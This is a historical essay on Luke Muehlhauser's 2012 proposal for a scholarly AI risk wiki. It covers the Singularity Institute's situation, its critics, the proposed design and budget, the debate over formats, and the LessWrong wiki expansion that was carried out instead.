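# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 proposal for a scholarly AI risk wiki

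## The Singularity Institute in 2012 and the wiki it considered building

In 2012, the Singularity Institute, a small American nonprofit, considered building a scholarly wiki on AI risk. Its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, described the plan and asked for comments in *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The wiki was to hold more than a hundred linked articles on "AI risk", by which the institute meant the risk that events caused by AI end human civilisation. GreaterWrong, an alternative reader for LessWrong, dates the post to 25 May 2012.

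Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the institute in 2000. Its first aim was to create "friendly" AI, a very capable machine whose goals agree with human values. *Timeline of AI safety* records that this aim shifted over the next dozen years towards reducing the risk of unfriendly AI. The organisation became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser listed its distinctive output as a yearly conference, a popular work of Harry Potter fan fiction, and the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long run of essays on how to reason well. The institute also maintained LessWrong, the site that had grown up around those essays. Muehlhauser pointed to the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for peer-reviewed papers and academic standing.

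Muehlhauser joined the institute as an intern in April 2011, when by his account it was in poor shape, and was soon running it. From August 2011 he took on nearly a dozen "remote researchers", most of them part-time contractors. They were to write much of the wiki.

They would have had few papers to draw on. Muehlhauser's 2012 bibliography of AI risk has 89 entries. He wrote in the proposal that anyone who wanted a clear view of the subject had to read several books, hundreds of articles and blog posts, and the archives of a private mailing list and several forums. The reader then had to spend dozens of hours talking with the few people who knew the rest, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong.

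### Karnofsky's critique and the donor series

On 11 May, two weeks before the proposal, Holden Karnofsky (2012) published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the most thorough outside criticism the institute had yet received. Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and he explained why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. His post drew 1,277 comments on LessWrong, compared with 57 for the wiki proposal.

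Karnofsky had three main objections to the institute's reasoning. First, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute built an AI it believed to be friendly, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument. Second, he thought the institute had overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool, which ranks the options and leaves the choice to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. Third, he found its picture of the future too specific, because it relied on a sudden jump to general AI that nobody had publicly argued for. He also had doubts about the organisation, which had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080.

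For the wiki, though, a more general complaint mattered most. Karnofsky wrote that he could not build a tight case against the institute because its own arguments were too vague. He had looked for an argument that advanced AI must be an agent, but could not find one in the papers people sent him. A 2012 paper by Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon cited Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom on this point. In Karnofsky's reading, those three simply assumed that a question-answering machine would be an agent in a box. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro made having goals part of the definition of AI.

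Muehlhauser had read a draft and largely agreed. He replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or "incorrect but not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing".

Some of the institute's sympathisers had the same trouble. In the comments, the philosopher Nick Beckstead wrote that most accounts of its views fell short in clarity, completeness, concision, accessibility and "credibility signals". He argued that this made good objections harder to write, so the institute should take weak criticism as a sign that its presentation needed work. The blogger Chris Hallquist had been trying to write about Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how suddenly AI would transform the world. Even after filling the gaps in Yudkowsky's case with his own best guesses, he had very little to show. Another reader was summarising the debate, and the outline alone ran to 28 pages.

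Muehlhauser quoted Beckstead and Hallquist in the proposal but did not mention Karnofsky. The idea was older than Karnofsky's critique. More than a year earlier, Muehlhauser had argued that the institute should publish short, clear, scholarly articles, but cost had prevented it. Karnofsky's post probably made the need more urgent. In his July reply to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser conceded that the institute's arguments were "often vague" and listed the wiki first among the projects the institute could do better than Bostrom's group.

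The proposal was also meant to raise funds, as part of a series called "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction" in which Muehlhauser told donors what their money could buy. He offered the wiki as one example, still under cost-benefit analysis. One commenter replied that almost any use of money sounds attractive when described alone, and asked for the three best alternatives. Muehlhauser promised to describe some over the following weeks. By 2 June he had posted "Funding Good Research", "Short Primers on Crucial Topics", "Building the AI Risk Research Community" and several more.

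### Scholarpedia and the design of the wiki

Muehlhauser told his readers to "think Scholarpedia", an encyclopedia that Eugene Izhikevich, a neuroscientist in San Diego, had started in February 2006. Open Access News (2006) reproduced its early front page, which explained how it differed from Wikipedia. Both sites ran on MediaWiki and let visitors revise articles, but on Scholarpedia an invited or publicly elected expert wrote each article, and anonymous reviewers examined it.

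The procedure has since become more elaborate, according to Scholarpedia's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An author proposes a topic and finds a sponsor, who must already curate another article and must vouch that at least one author is an established expert. The author then writes the article and invites reviewers. Two curators must accept it under their own names, and any editor or invited reviewer can reject it anonymously. On publication, the most established author becomes its curator. Anyone with an account may then edit the article, but the public does not see a change until the curator or at least two previous contributors approve it.

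Academics have a reason to write for Scholarpedia because their careers depend on professional credit and its articles count as publications. Each article has named authors, a permanent identifier and a place in a journal.

Muehlhauser's wiki would have kept much of Scholarpedia's model. It too would run on MediaWiki and be free to read. Only selected authors could create or edit articles, and experts in each field would curate them. Articles would be about as difficult as those in *Scientific American*. Scholarpedia's stated standard was the same, but Muehlhauser thought many of its articles missed it, and he wanted his to reach general educated readers as well as specialists. He would also add a citation system, a MediaWiki extension called Biblio, perhaps with support for BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. Articles would link to one another so that readers could go straight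 to the step in the argument they doubted.

The largest departure was that the wiki would have no formal peer review. Authors would instead keep revising their articles in response to comments from experts. Muehlhauser noted that many of these experts already worked on such risks or took part in LessWrong. At first, the editors would be the institute's researchers, and most of the authors would be its staff, associates and remote researchers. When a commenter asked whether he would invite people from outside, he answered "Certainly!" and mentioned Bostrom's group, researchers trying to build general AI and other specialists. The institute would still have decided who could write and what stayed in the wiki.

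The wiki's lack of peer review would have been a real drawback given Beckstead's complaint, because peer review is the usual sign of credibility. As a partial remedy, Muehlhauser suggested that authors could combine one to three wiki articles into a paper, publish it in a journal, and then put the material on the wiki with a citation to the journal version.

The institute could offer writers less professional credit than Scholarpedia could, and it planned to pay them. Their fees made up most of the project's estimated cost of about $460,000 over two years.

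Scholarpedia's record gives the model only qualified support. By May 2009 its authors included four Fields Medal winners and sixteen Nobel laureates, so the arrangement could attract eminent people. Growth later almost stopped. The site had 1,804 content pages in November 2018 and 1,816 peer-reviewed articles in December 2022, and it added seven articles in 2024. Brain Corporation, a robotics company that Izhikevich co-founded, pays the site's basic running costs.

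### The example articles

Muehlhauser listed 111 example titles. Four are the names of people: Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Ben Goertzel. Goertzel was an AI researcher who was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, and he thought the institute's fears were exaggerated.

A large group concerns decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. "Causal Decision Theory" is the view that you should pick the act with the best effects, and "Evidential Decision Theory" is the view that you should pick the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. In "Counterfactual Mugging", a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. The puzzle is whether you should pay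 once the coin has landed tails. The "5 and 10 Problem" is about an agent that reasons about its own program while choosing between $5 and $10. If the agent can prove that it will take the $5, then every statement that begins "if I take the $10" is true in logic, including the statement that taking the $10 leads to something worse. The agent may therefore take the $5.

Other entries set out arguments that human-level AI is possible. The "Emulation Argument" is that the brain is a physical system, which a powerful enough computer could in principle imitate. The "Evolutionary Argument" is that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate engineering should be able to do it too. The "Extensibility Argument" is that whatever method produces a machine as intelligent as a person can probably be improved until it produces a more intelligent one. "AGI Skepticism" would presumably have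 covered the doubters' views. Two further entries cover ideas that much of the case for danger depends on. According to the "Orthogonality Thesis", almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The "Instrumental Convergence Thesis" is that agents with very different goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and their own survival.

The list also covers kinds of AI system. "Tool AI" and "Oracle AI" cover the distinction that Karnofsky had found missing from the literature. Goertzel's "Nanny AI" would be somewhat smarter than people and would watch over them while holding back anything more powerful. "AIXI" is Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal learning agent, which no real computer could run in full. AIXI treats itself as separate from its surroundings, so it might drop an anvil on its own head without foreseeing the consequences. Another entry,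 the "Anvil Problem", covers this flaw.

In ethics, "Complexity of Value" is the claim that no short formula captures what people care about, and "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. "Infinities in Ethics" covers the problem of adding up moral value in an infinite universe, where no finite good deed changes the infinite total.

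The strategic entries, such as "AI Arms Races", are about what governments, researchers and donors should do. "Information Hazards" are harms that can come from spreading true information, and "Differential Intellectual Progress" means advancing the understanding needed for safety faster than the ability to build powerful machines. An "AGI Sputnik Moment" would be a demonstration striking enough to set off a national race, as the Soviet satellite did in 1957.

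Muehlhauser said most of these articles would contain research that nobody had published in any form, even as a blog comment. It existed only in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong. The list of titles gives some reason to doubt this strong claim. By a rough count, 27 of the titles, including "Game Theory", "Machine Learning" and "Moore's Law", are subjects with large literatures, and another four are people. Most of the 111 articles means at least 56, so unless the entries on those subjects and people also contained new material, about seven in ten of the remaining 80 would have needed some. Muehlhauser also expected that authors could largely paraphrase some of the articles from existing papers.

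Outsiders had no way to check arguments the institute had not written down. In the exchange after Hallquist's comment, one reader suggested that the simplest explanation for the gaps in Yudkowsky's case was that he had nothing important to fill them with. Muehlhauser, however, described gifted mathematicians who came to the institute with sound objections to the Sequences, heard the missing arguments in conversation, and left largely persuaded. His account is some evidence that the unwritten arguments existed, though he was an interested party and the mathematicians had sought the institute out. By November the institute was describing its plan more modestly. *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) presents the proposed wiki as "a large set of summary articles", organized by how they relate to the main debates about AI risk.

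## The case for a modular reference and the objections to it

Muehlhauser did not number the steps of his argument for the wiki, but *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* contains five:

1. The case for concern about AI depends on many separate claims.
2. Different readers doubt different claims.
3. No author can answer all those doubts in a single paper, however long.
4. Much of the reasoning that would answer them exists only in a few people's heads and private notes.
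5. Linked articles would therefore serve readers and researchers best.

Commenters disagreed about what the institute should write first, which format it should use and who should control the text. Few disputed that the case has many parts or that people get stuck at different ones.

### Three readers and one long paper

Muehlhauser imagined three readers. The first accepts physicalism (the view that the mind is wholly physical) and the orthogonality thesis, and expects human-level AI fairly soon, but wonders why people could not keep a dangerous AI locked in a sealed computer. This reader would go straight to the articles on "AI boxing". The second is unsure when human-level AI will arrive and would begin with the articles on timelines. The third shares most of the concern about AI risk but sees no reason to prefer humane values to whatever values a machine happens to have, and would turn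 to the article on that question.

For contrast, Muehlhauser pointed to a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, which he considered clear and scholarly. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) argues in three steps that machines will reach human intelligence, soon afterwards exceed it, and then go as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. The paper is 59 pages long (pages 7 to 65 of its journal, though Muehlhauser gave its length as 65 pages), but he thought that even a paper of this size could cover only a tiny part of the evidence and objections.

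Chalmers numbered his premises so that opponents could see what they had to deny. A reader can also skip to any section, so a linear paper already offers some of what Muehlhauser wanted. Of Muehlhauser's three readers, the one interested in boxing would find about four pages, where Chalmers argues that people must observe a confined AI to get any use from it, and that a superintelligence in contact with them could talk its way out. He still recommends confinement for earlier, weaker systems. There is about a page on timelines, where Chalmers says he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thinks it more likely than not before 2100. The reader who doubts that human values deserve priority would find very little. Chalmers grants that there is a case for calling the replacement of humans objectively good, but he declines to settle the matter. About twenty pages cover uploading,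 the transfer of a human mind to a computer, which none of the three readers had asked about.

This supports Muehlhauser's claim about depth, and the response to the paper supports his claim that readers' interests diverge. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers acknowledges 26 commentaries, some of which engaged with his argument while others took the subject in different directions.

But readers who jump to the claim they doubt can misjudge its importance. Muehlhauser's example makes physicalism look necessary to the argument, yet Chalmers holds that consciousness is something over and above the physical, and he avoids the problem by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. A reader who rejected physicalism might wrongly conclude that the whole case had failed.

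Readers can also make the opposite mistake of accepting the whole argument because each claim seems likely. If the case needs five independent claims and a reader, after following the links, gives each a probability of 80%, the probability that all five are true is only about 33%. Someone has to assess the claims together, and none of the 111 example titles is plainly an overview of the whole argument.

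One commenter, who ran a private wiki for Bostrom's institute, thought at most a dozen pages would be enough if they summarised the core arguments and linked to more advanced material. Muehlhauser replied that the commenter might be right.

### The intended audience

When asked whether academics would take a wiki seriously, Muehlhauser replied that most would not engage with AI risk unless they were already open to the main premises or came to care through personal conversation. He did not think that single articles, in a journal or on a wiki, usually persuaded anyone to care. He expected the wiki to help mainly people who accepted the premises but had not noticed their implications, and people open-minded enough to follow a clear explanation. He expected it to help readers with strong contrary intuitions, such as "more intelligence implies more benevolence", much less.

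That leaves out some serious opponents. Chalmers discusses a respectable form of the benevolence view, which he takes from Kant. If a fully rational being is also fully moral, an explosion of intelligence might bring an explosion of morality. Chalmers leans towards Hume's contrary view but says he cannot be certain. The promise that every reader could go to the premise they doubted was therefore most useful to people with mild doubts.

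Muehlhauser particularly wanted to reach people with exceptional mathematical ability, whom he called "ubermaths". By his account, such a person typically spent a dozen hours or more on the papers and blog posts and became interested, but did not contact the staff. Some asked an AI expert and received a critique of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who forecast the singularity from trends in computing. Others commented on LessWrong without revealing their talent. Only a few contacted the staff and heard the missing arguments.

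A wiki would let such people understand the institute's thinking without taking hours of staff time, and would show them that serious work was going on and where they might contribute. The account is plausible, but the institute could observe only the people who eventually made themselves known. It could not easily tell whether the majority who stayed silent had been confused by gaps in the argument or had understood it and disagreed.

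The benefit to researchers is easier to accept because it does not depend on changing anyone's mind. In an established field, a writer can borrow references that others have found, but someone writing on AI risk in 2012 had to find most of their own.

### Wiki articles and journal articles

Muehlhauser thought that a good wiki article would cost almost as much as a journal article, provided the author was not particular about the journal. The journal article would gain credibility from peer review and might attract the press. The wiki article would be more useful because it linked directly to explanations of the surrounding issues. Nor did he think journals brought more readers, since more people read Bostrom's papers on his own website than in print. He had made a similar point in *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*, where he added that journal articles took a lot of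 time and money and that reviewers disliked novelty. (SIAI was an abbreviation of the institute's earlier name.)

Muehlhauser still defended papers. In a June 2012 LessWrong exchange, *academic papers are a terrible way to discuss Friendly AI*, he said that busy people used peer review to decide what to read, and that writing a paper forced him to be clear and to cite related work. Papers also saved the staff from explaining everything in person, though he thought the wiki would probably do this better.

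The same exchange contains some evidence for the linear format. Muehlhauser named Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny as two people who had come to the subject through Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste". Another participant said Bostrom's papers had greatly increased their own interest, mostly because the papers were clear, rigorous and self-contained. These few cases prove little, but they give papers at least a small record of drawing people in, which the proposed wiki lacked. A self-contained paper also lets its author decide what the reader needs to know and in what order, an advantage that linked articles lack.

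### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and regular LessWrong contributor, made the most damaging criticism. He wanted the institute to spend its resources on other things, beginning with having its researchers write down their unpublished ideas as concisely and completely as possible, in posts or papers. He also suggested improving the existing LessWrong wiki and turning AI risk into a proper academic discipline.

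Wei Dai had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to set out the basics of a subject systematically, in preparation for "getting to the good stuff", and then stop before he reached it. Wei Dai gave two series of posts as examples and did not want the institute to repeat the pattern on a larger scale. One of the series was still covering early history on 31 March, when Muehlhauser posted *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas and arguments that builds on a previous post about history.

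Muehlhauser answered that all three suggestions were already being carried out. Carl Shulman, for instance, was writing up some of the unpublished ideas on a blog. Muehlhauser's answer did not address the warning about groundwork.

The objection uses the fourth step of Muehlhauser's argument against the fifth. If the missing reasoning was in a few people's heads, the scarce resource was their time. Remote researchers could paraphrase Chalmers but could not write down an argument that nobody had told them. Another commenter concluded that the institute should use whatever format its researchers liked writing in, because the difficulty was "getting that content out of minds".

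Muehlhauser gave a partial answer in the June exchange. When a critic suggested that the institute could simply write well-organised blog posts with citations, Muehlhauser replied that this took far more effort than it seemed, and that Yudkowsky found such work very difficult. Yudkowsky's paper on coherent extrapolated volition cites nothing, although philosophers had discussed its subject for centuries. Paid assistants could have supplied the references and context, so the wiki would have saved the experts some work once they had explained their ideas.

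A supporter of the wiki considered publishing the new material first as rough posts, which readers already familiar with the basics could help improve. But people would judge the institute's case by these drafts, whatever the disclaimer said. The institute would be glad if a draft convinced them, but would ask them to suspend judgement if it made them more doubtful. That would violate conservation of expected evidence, a rule of probability under which you cannot treat a test as support if it succeeds and ignore it if it fails. The supporter liked the plan less after writing it out and proposed a compromise in which new ideas would go straight into the permanent document and pages on familiar topics would begin as little more than links. This would have met most of Wei Dai's objection without giving up the wiki.

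### A book under version control

The same supporter realised that the arguments for keeping the institute's whole case in one up-to-date document applied to a book as well as a wiki. The book could be kept under version control, using software such as Git that records every change and lets several people work on the text.

A book has a fixed reading order, so a newcomer can start at the beginning, and the commenter looked forward to loading it onto friends' Kindles. Its source files would be in LaTeX, the typesetting system many scientists use, which would make it easier to turn chapters into papers. Outsiders could submit corrections for the editors to accept or reject. A wiki had the advantage that people already knew how to use one and needed no special software. Much of the planned content was also background on other people's work, which in a book would end up in an appendix. Another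 reader added that search engines index wikis and that anyone can link to a single page.

Both formats had an advantage over a series of papers because they could be continuously revised. If a researcher argues a point badly in one paper and corrects it in the next, readers have to read both, and the number of papers keeps growing. In a continuously revised document, they read only the corrected version.

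The commenter also saw wikis' openness to contributions as an advantage, but Muehlhauser's wiki would have accepted them only from selected authors. A book that accepted corrections from anybody would have been more open. Publishing the book online with links between chapters would have removed much of the remaining difference between the two formats.

### An academic field or a place for dissent

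In response to Wei Dai's wish for an academic discipline, Muehlhauser reported that a new conference, AGI-Impacts, would run alongside the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, and that the institute was discussing a prize for the best paper. He was also working with Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy on a survey of AI risk and the proposed solutions.

One commenter thought a separate conference was a mistake because the institute had no academic credibility to lend it. The commenter called academics "pack animals" who would not come to a territory that somebody else had staked out, and said the institute should start inside an existing field, such as machine ethics, learn its assumptions and extend it step by step. It could run a session at an established conference and perhaps persuade DARPA, the American military research agency, to fund some of the work. A wiki has the same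 weakness as a separate conference, since academics would have to come to it.

Someone else proposed a companion site where people could ask questions and vote on the answers, as programmers do on Stack Overflow. The questions would show which passages in the wiki were unclear. Visitors might also ask "where are those who disagree?", and an open site could attract those critics. No other proposal in the thread gave critics a place of their own. The proposer worried that the site might reward quick replies over careful ones, and another reader doubted that the subject had enough people to keep such a site going.

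### The institute's case or a neutral reference

Several supporters wanted a document in which the institute would maintain its own case, whereas an encyclopedia is supposed to describe its subject fairly. Muehlhauser's proposal combined the two aims. He did not assume the finished analysis would support the institute's "current, very specific positions", but he was "pretty sure" it would recommend considerable concern about AI risk.

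This concession allowed the wiki's authors to reject much of what the institute believed, but it still fixed the main conclusion in advance. The wiki's name was open to the same complaint. *Against "AI risk"*, an earlier LessWrong post, objects that the label assumes the important risks will come from AI before anyone has done the analysis. Wei Dai said in the wiki thread that he still disliked the phrase.

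Editorial control would have made disputes awkward. The supporter who suggested a book imagined someone wanting to add a criticism to the page on Yudkowsky, and the institute thinking the criticism silly. If the institute refused and told the critic to try Wikipedia, people might read more into the refusal than they should. The same commenter also saw a drawback in using the LessWrong wiki, where the institute would not have had the final say.

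Institutional control could also make the articles less candid. One participant observed that LessWrong members could bluntly dismiss the views of Pei Wang, a general AI researcher, while the institute's staff had to show the respect due to his standing. An official wiki might therefore have been too hard on the institute's critics or too polite to its colleagues. A commenter also worried that the people who originated the arguments would lose more face if they were publicly shown to be wrong, and suggested presenting conclusions as tentative, even those the writers were confident in.

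Peer review would have been only a weak safeguard. Muehlhauser said authors could usually ignore revisions they did not want to make, and that the institute could go to another journal if one insisted. Outside authors would have helped more, and he was willing to invite them. But he did not say in the proposal whether a critic such as Goertzel could write the article on "AGI Skepticism", or who would decide if the critic and the editors disagreed. Without a rule on these points, the wiki would have been a good statement of one side's case, with corrections made when the editors agreed to them.

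### The survey and *Superintelligence*

Two of the rival formats soon produced substantial works. One was a survey, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, which Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser (2012) posted in draft in November. It tries to cover all the major proposals, though it comments on them from "an SI-ish point of view". Before writing it, the three had not known all of these proposals themselves and had never met anyone who did. This supports Muehlhauser's complaint that the literature was scattered, and the survey shows that a paper could help with the problem.

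The draft was open for comments for a week. Sotala then hid it in case future publishers objected to early versions being in circulation. Muehlhauser had expected material to move easily between the wiki and journals, and Sotala's decision was a small sign that it might not always do so.

Sotala (2013), in *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, announced the technical report, now with Yampolskiy as the only co-author, and called it the paper he was proudest of. The journal version, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), appeared in *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal, in December 2014 and offers "a map of the field to newcomers and veterans alike". In 33 pages, Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on AI and safe internal design, and briefly assess each group. Readers can go directly to the proposal that interests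 them, much as they could have on the wiki.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) showed that one exceptional writer could produce a general statement of the case. It covers many of the topics on Muehlhauser's list, including the orthogonality thesis, boxing and the difference between tools and oracles, in one continuous argument. Muehlhauser had said that scholars as skilled and productive as Bostrom were extremely rare and that almost none of them cared about AI risk, so part of the wiki's appeal was that many less exceptional writers could share the work.

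Sotala and Yampolskiy had already written their survey when *Superintelligence* came out, and the book contained proposals they had not covered. They had no time to revise the survey before publication, so they mentioned the book in a footnote.

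## The cost estimate, the upkeep problem and what was built in 2012

Muehlhauser was still estimating the wiki's cost when he described it to donors, and he called his figures "ballpark numbers". In *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* he listed three expenses that together would cover all 111 example articles over 24 months.

| Item | Basis | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute staff | 1,920 hours at about $25 an hour | $48,000 | 10.4% |
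| Remote researchers and writers | $16,000 a month | $384,000 | 83.1% |
| Design, development and hosting | Lump sum | $30,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | | $462,000 | |

That works out at about $4,160 an article. At the remote researchers' starting rate of $14 an hour, $384,000 would have bought about 27,400 hours, enough for thirteen people to work 20 hours a week for two years. The institute already had roughly that many remote researchers, so $384,000 is close to the cost of putting the existing team on the wiki. Each article would have had nearly 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work, though less if the writers earned more than the starting rate.

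In the staff item, Muehlhauser described 1,920 hours as 80 hours a week for 24 months, but a commenter pointed out that it was 80 hours a month. Eighty hours a week would be about 8,320 hours, which would cost $208,000 at the same $25 an hour and raise the project's total to $622,000.

Muehlhauser probably meant the monthly figure, since the $48,000 follows from it. But 80 hours a month is about half of one full-time job. In that time, the staff would have had to direct about thirteen writers and finish more than one article a week, with about 17 staff hours for each. They would also have had to pass on the unpublished reasoning that Muehlhauser wanted in most of the articles. Bostrom and Armstrong, who knew some of this reasoning, worked at Oxford, and the estimate doesn't include their time. The total was therefore more likely too low than too high.

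The estimated cost of the wiki, $231,000 a year for two years, was already a great deal of money for the institute. In December 2012 the institute, soon to be renamed MIRI, asked donors for $115,000, which a group of supporters had promised to match, for a total of $230,000. Each year of the wiki would have used up a fundraiser of that size. Muehlhauser had reported that summer that raising money was a challenge and that one donor had failed to pay a promised $46,000.

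### What else the money could buy

Kaj Sotala, later lead author on the survey of responses to AI risk, was the commenter who had asked Muehlhauser for the three best alternatives. He thought the wiki sounded promising, but he could not tell from one project's price which project would be most useful to fund.

Two days after the proposal, Muehlhauser quoted this comment in another post and gave donors a comparison. The institute had recently granted the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000 for an introductory paper on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's account of how an agent should choose. Briggs had to publish it in one of ten named journals. The wiki's list included an article on the same theory at about a fifth of the price. Muehlhauser's view that the two kinds of article cost about the same did not apply here, because the institute was very particular about the journal.

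For the price of the wiki, the institute could have commissioned 23 such papers. The papers would have had the academic standing that the wiki lacked, but they would have covered only a fifth of the topics, and nobody would have kept them up to date. Muehlhauser did not say which he would fund first. Another commenter thought the total cost hardly mattered and that the institute should compare the cost of writing for a wiki with that of writing for a journal.

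A donor could fund just part of the wiki, since Muehlhauser expected it to have some value even with only some of the articles. The administrator of the private wiki at Bostrom's institute had suggested a dozen pages at most. At the average price per article, a dozen would have cost about $50,000, or somewhat more including the site itself.

### The $30,000 for the site

Several commenters argued about the smallest item in the estimate, the cost of building and running the website. One allowed $500 a month for hosting and maintenance, which they considered generous, and calculated that this left $18,000 for design and development. At the staff rate of $25 an hour, that would pay for 720 hours of work, which the commenter thought far too much for a fairly simple site running on free software.

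Someone replied that an online community takes much more time to run than this critic thought. They said that video-game clans with just over a hundred members often need three or four administrators, each working at least five hours a week, and that the wiki would have to become "the scientific AI risk version of TV Tropes", a huge fan-written wiki about storytelling. At five hours a week each, three administrators would work 1,560 hours in two years, about four-fifths of all the staff time in the budget. But Muehlhauser planned a closed site with selected authors, so there would have been no such community to manage.

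A maintainer of the LessWrong wiki said from experience that removing spam and helping people whom the automatic blocks had caught by mistake took 5 to 15 minutes a day. The maintainer estimated the total at about three hours a month, possibly as much as seven and a half, and did not try to review regular users' edits. The critic replied that spam belonged under a different heading, and that even three hours a week for two years would leave 408 of the 720 hours unexplained. The critic added that a closed wiki would have less spam but would also bring fewer of the benefits of an open one.

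The critic was probably right about the cost of design, but removing the whole $18,000 would have cut the total by only 4%. Muehlhauser's budget covered 24 months and included nothing for maintaining the finished articles, which was a bigger problem.

### Paid and volunteer labour

One commenter warned that the internet is "littered with abandoned wikis" and asked why anyone would spend an hour revising an article on this one after the launch. The Future of Humanity Institute's private wiki had already done poorly. That wiki's administrator wrote that a public wiki would be an embarrassment if nobody kept it up to date, and doubted that enough people had the free time to maintain one after "the first flush of interest".

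Muehlhauser had seen the Oxford wiki and thought it hadn't grown because nobody had invested enough money in it. His institute would build a wiki only if it had the funds to do it properly. When someone asked whether he was confident that he could turn a budget into sustained activity, he answered "Not 100%, obviously", but said that most of the work of developing the wiki would be paid. The administrator instead thought that a wiki needed people who knew how to run one and keep others involved, and admitted to lacking those skills. Another commenter sensibly warned against drawing too much from a single failed wiki.

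Some upkeep would have been affordable. One remote researcher working 20 hours a week at the starting rate could have repaired links and added new papers for under $15,000 a year, about 3% of the cost of building the wiki. But deciding whether an argument about decision theory still held up would have required one of the few experts, whose time was already scarce.

Muehlhauser had no hope of building the wiki with volunteers alone. When a reader offered a large amount of unpaid time and suggested that many others would do the same, he quoted GiveWell's *A good volunteer is hard to find* in reply. Between September 2010 and May 2011, 34 people wrote to GiveWell asking to volunteer. GiveWell's test for applicants was to correct the formatting of a list of sources, which took two to four hours. Ten people never answered the email that described the work, thirteen received the test but did not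 complete it, and four completed the test but not the real assignment that followed. Only seven did anything useful. GiveWell concluded that almost 80% of the applicants had failed to complete a single assignment. That figure includes the four who completed the test, and without them it is 68%.

Muehlhauser had six to eight productive volunteers of his own, but he said that an excited email gave him "almost no information" about whether its author would really help. Another reader objected that if one in five people who write in turn out to be useful, compared with one in a hundred million of those who don't, the email provides more than 20 bits of information, where each bit doubles the odds. Muehlhauser answered that the true share was much lower than one in five. The reader was right that the email distinguishes its author from the general public, but Muehlhauser was choosing only among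 people who had sent one.

The institute was also slow to use the help it had. The reader who offered to volunteer had already written several times without getting a reply. MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) describes a new system, launched that autumn, in which volunteers earned points for completing tasks and could see what others were doing. Malo Bourgon, the project manager, said that each month the institute had "hundreds of hours of work we just can't afford to do". It would have struggled to find another 80 hours a month for a wiki.

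### The expansion of the LessWrong wiki

The institute did carry out the cheaper plan Wei Dai had suggested in May, which was to add entries on missing topics to the LessWrong wiki and link them to existing posts and papers. Muehlhauser already had this on his list of tasks for remote researchers. Later in the thread he reported that three people were improving the wiki and adding every missing page from the proposal's list.

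The supporter who wanted a single document for the institute's case had also recommended starting on the LessWrong wiki. It was already running, needed no further spending on design or hosting, and might attract some volunteers. The LessWrong name on the pages and the lack of control over the text mattered mainly in the long run, so the institute could write there first and copy the material to its own site when there was enough.

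Sotala, whom the institute hired as a researcher that year, managed the work. GreaterWrong's post index lists him as the author of the report on it, *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki*, dated 7 November 2012. He wrote that the institute had "massively improved" the wiki "in preparation for a more ambitious scholarly AI risk wiki". He thanked eleven people for creating or greatly expanding articles. They included Alex Altair, another new researcher at the institute, and Armstrong, one of the four people whose unpublished ideas Muehlhauser had wanted to record.

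The work took five to six months, compared with the estimated two years, but it was also less ambitious. Wei Dai had asked for entries that pointed to existing work, whereas Muehlhauser had wanted new research in most of the articles. Sotala put content before presentation, and some articles still had errors in grammar and style, which he hoped LessWrong's readers would correct.

In the comments, one reader listed twelve more articles that LessWrong's members ought to write or expand. Members later wrote eight of them, including one on the doomsday argument, which infers from our place in the order of human births that humanity will probably not last very long. One member, AlexMennen, wrote seven of the eight. Volunteers could produce articles, but nearly all of this work depended on one person.

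Upkeep was an issue from the first day. A commenter asked whether anyone was watching the new pages, in case people made them less accurate while tidying the prose. One of the wiki's regular spam-fighters had followed many of the edits. A contributor thanked him for his help when automatic spam bans had hit the project's own writers. Someone else wanted a registration test that only a real LessWrong reader could pass. The report drew ten comments, far fewer than the proposal had.

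### The plans for 2013

A month later, the institute's published plans did not include the scholarly wiki. MIRI told donors that after twelve years of building a movement it had enough supporters to "pivot to research". It planned to publish a series by Yudkowsky on the open problems in friendly AI and several papers, including Sotala's survey, and to try to recruit first-rate mathematicians for a research team. Its list of the year's accomplishments included the new press kit but not the improvements to the LessWrong wiki.

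The institute still intended to make its main texts more accessible, but as electronic books. One would be an edited version of the debate with Hanson, in which Hallquist had found Yudkowsky's arguments hard to reconstruct. Editing the debate would be much cheaper than writing out the missing steps in his arguments. The institute was still surveying other projects for their "likely cost and strategic impact", and the wiki may have been one of them.

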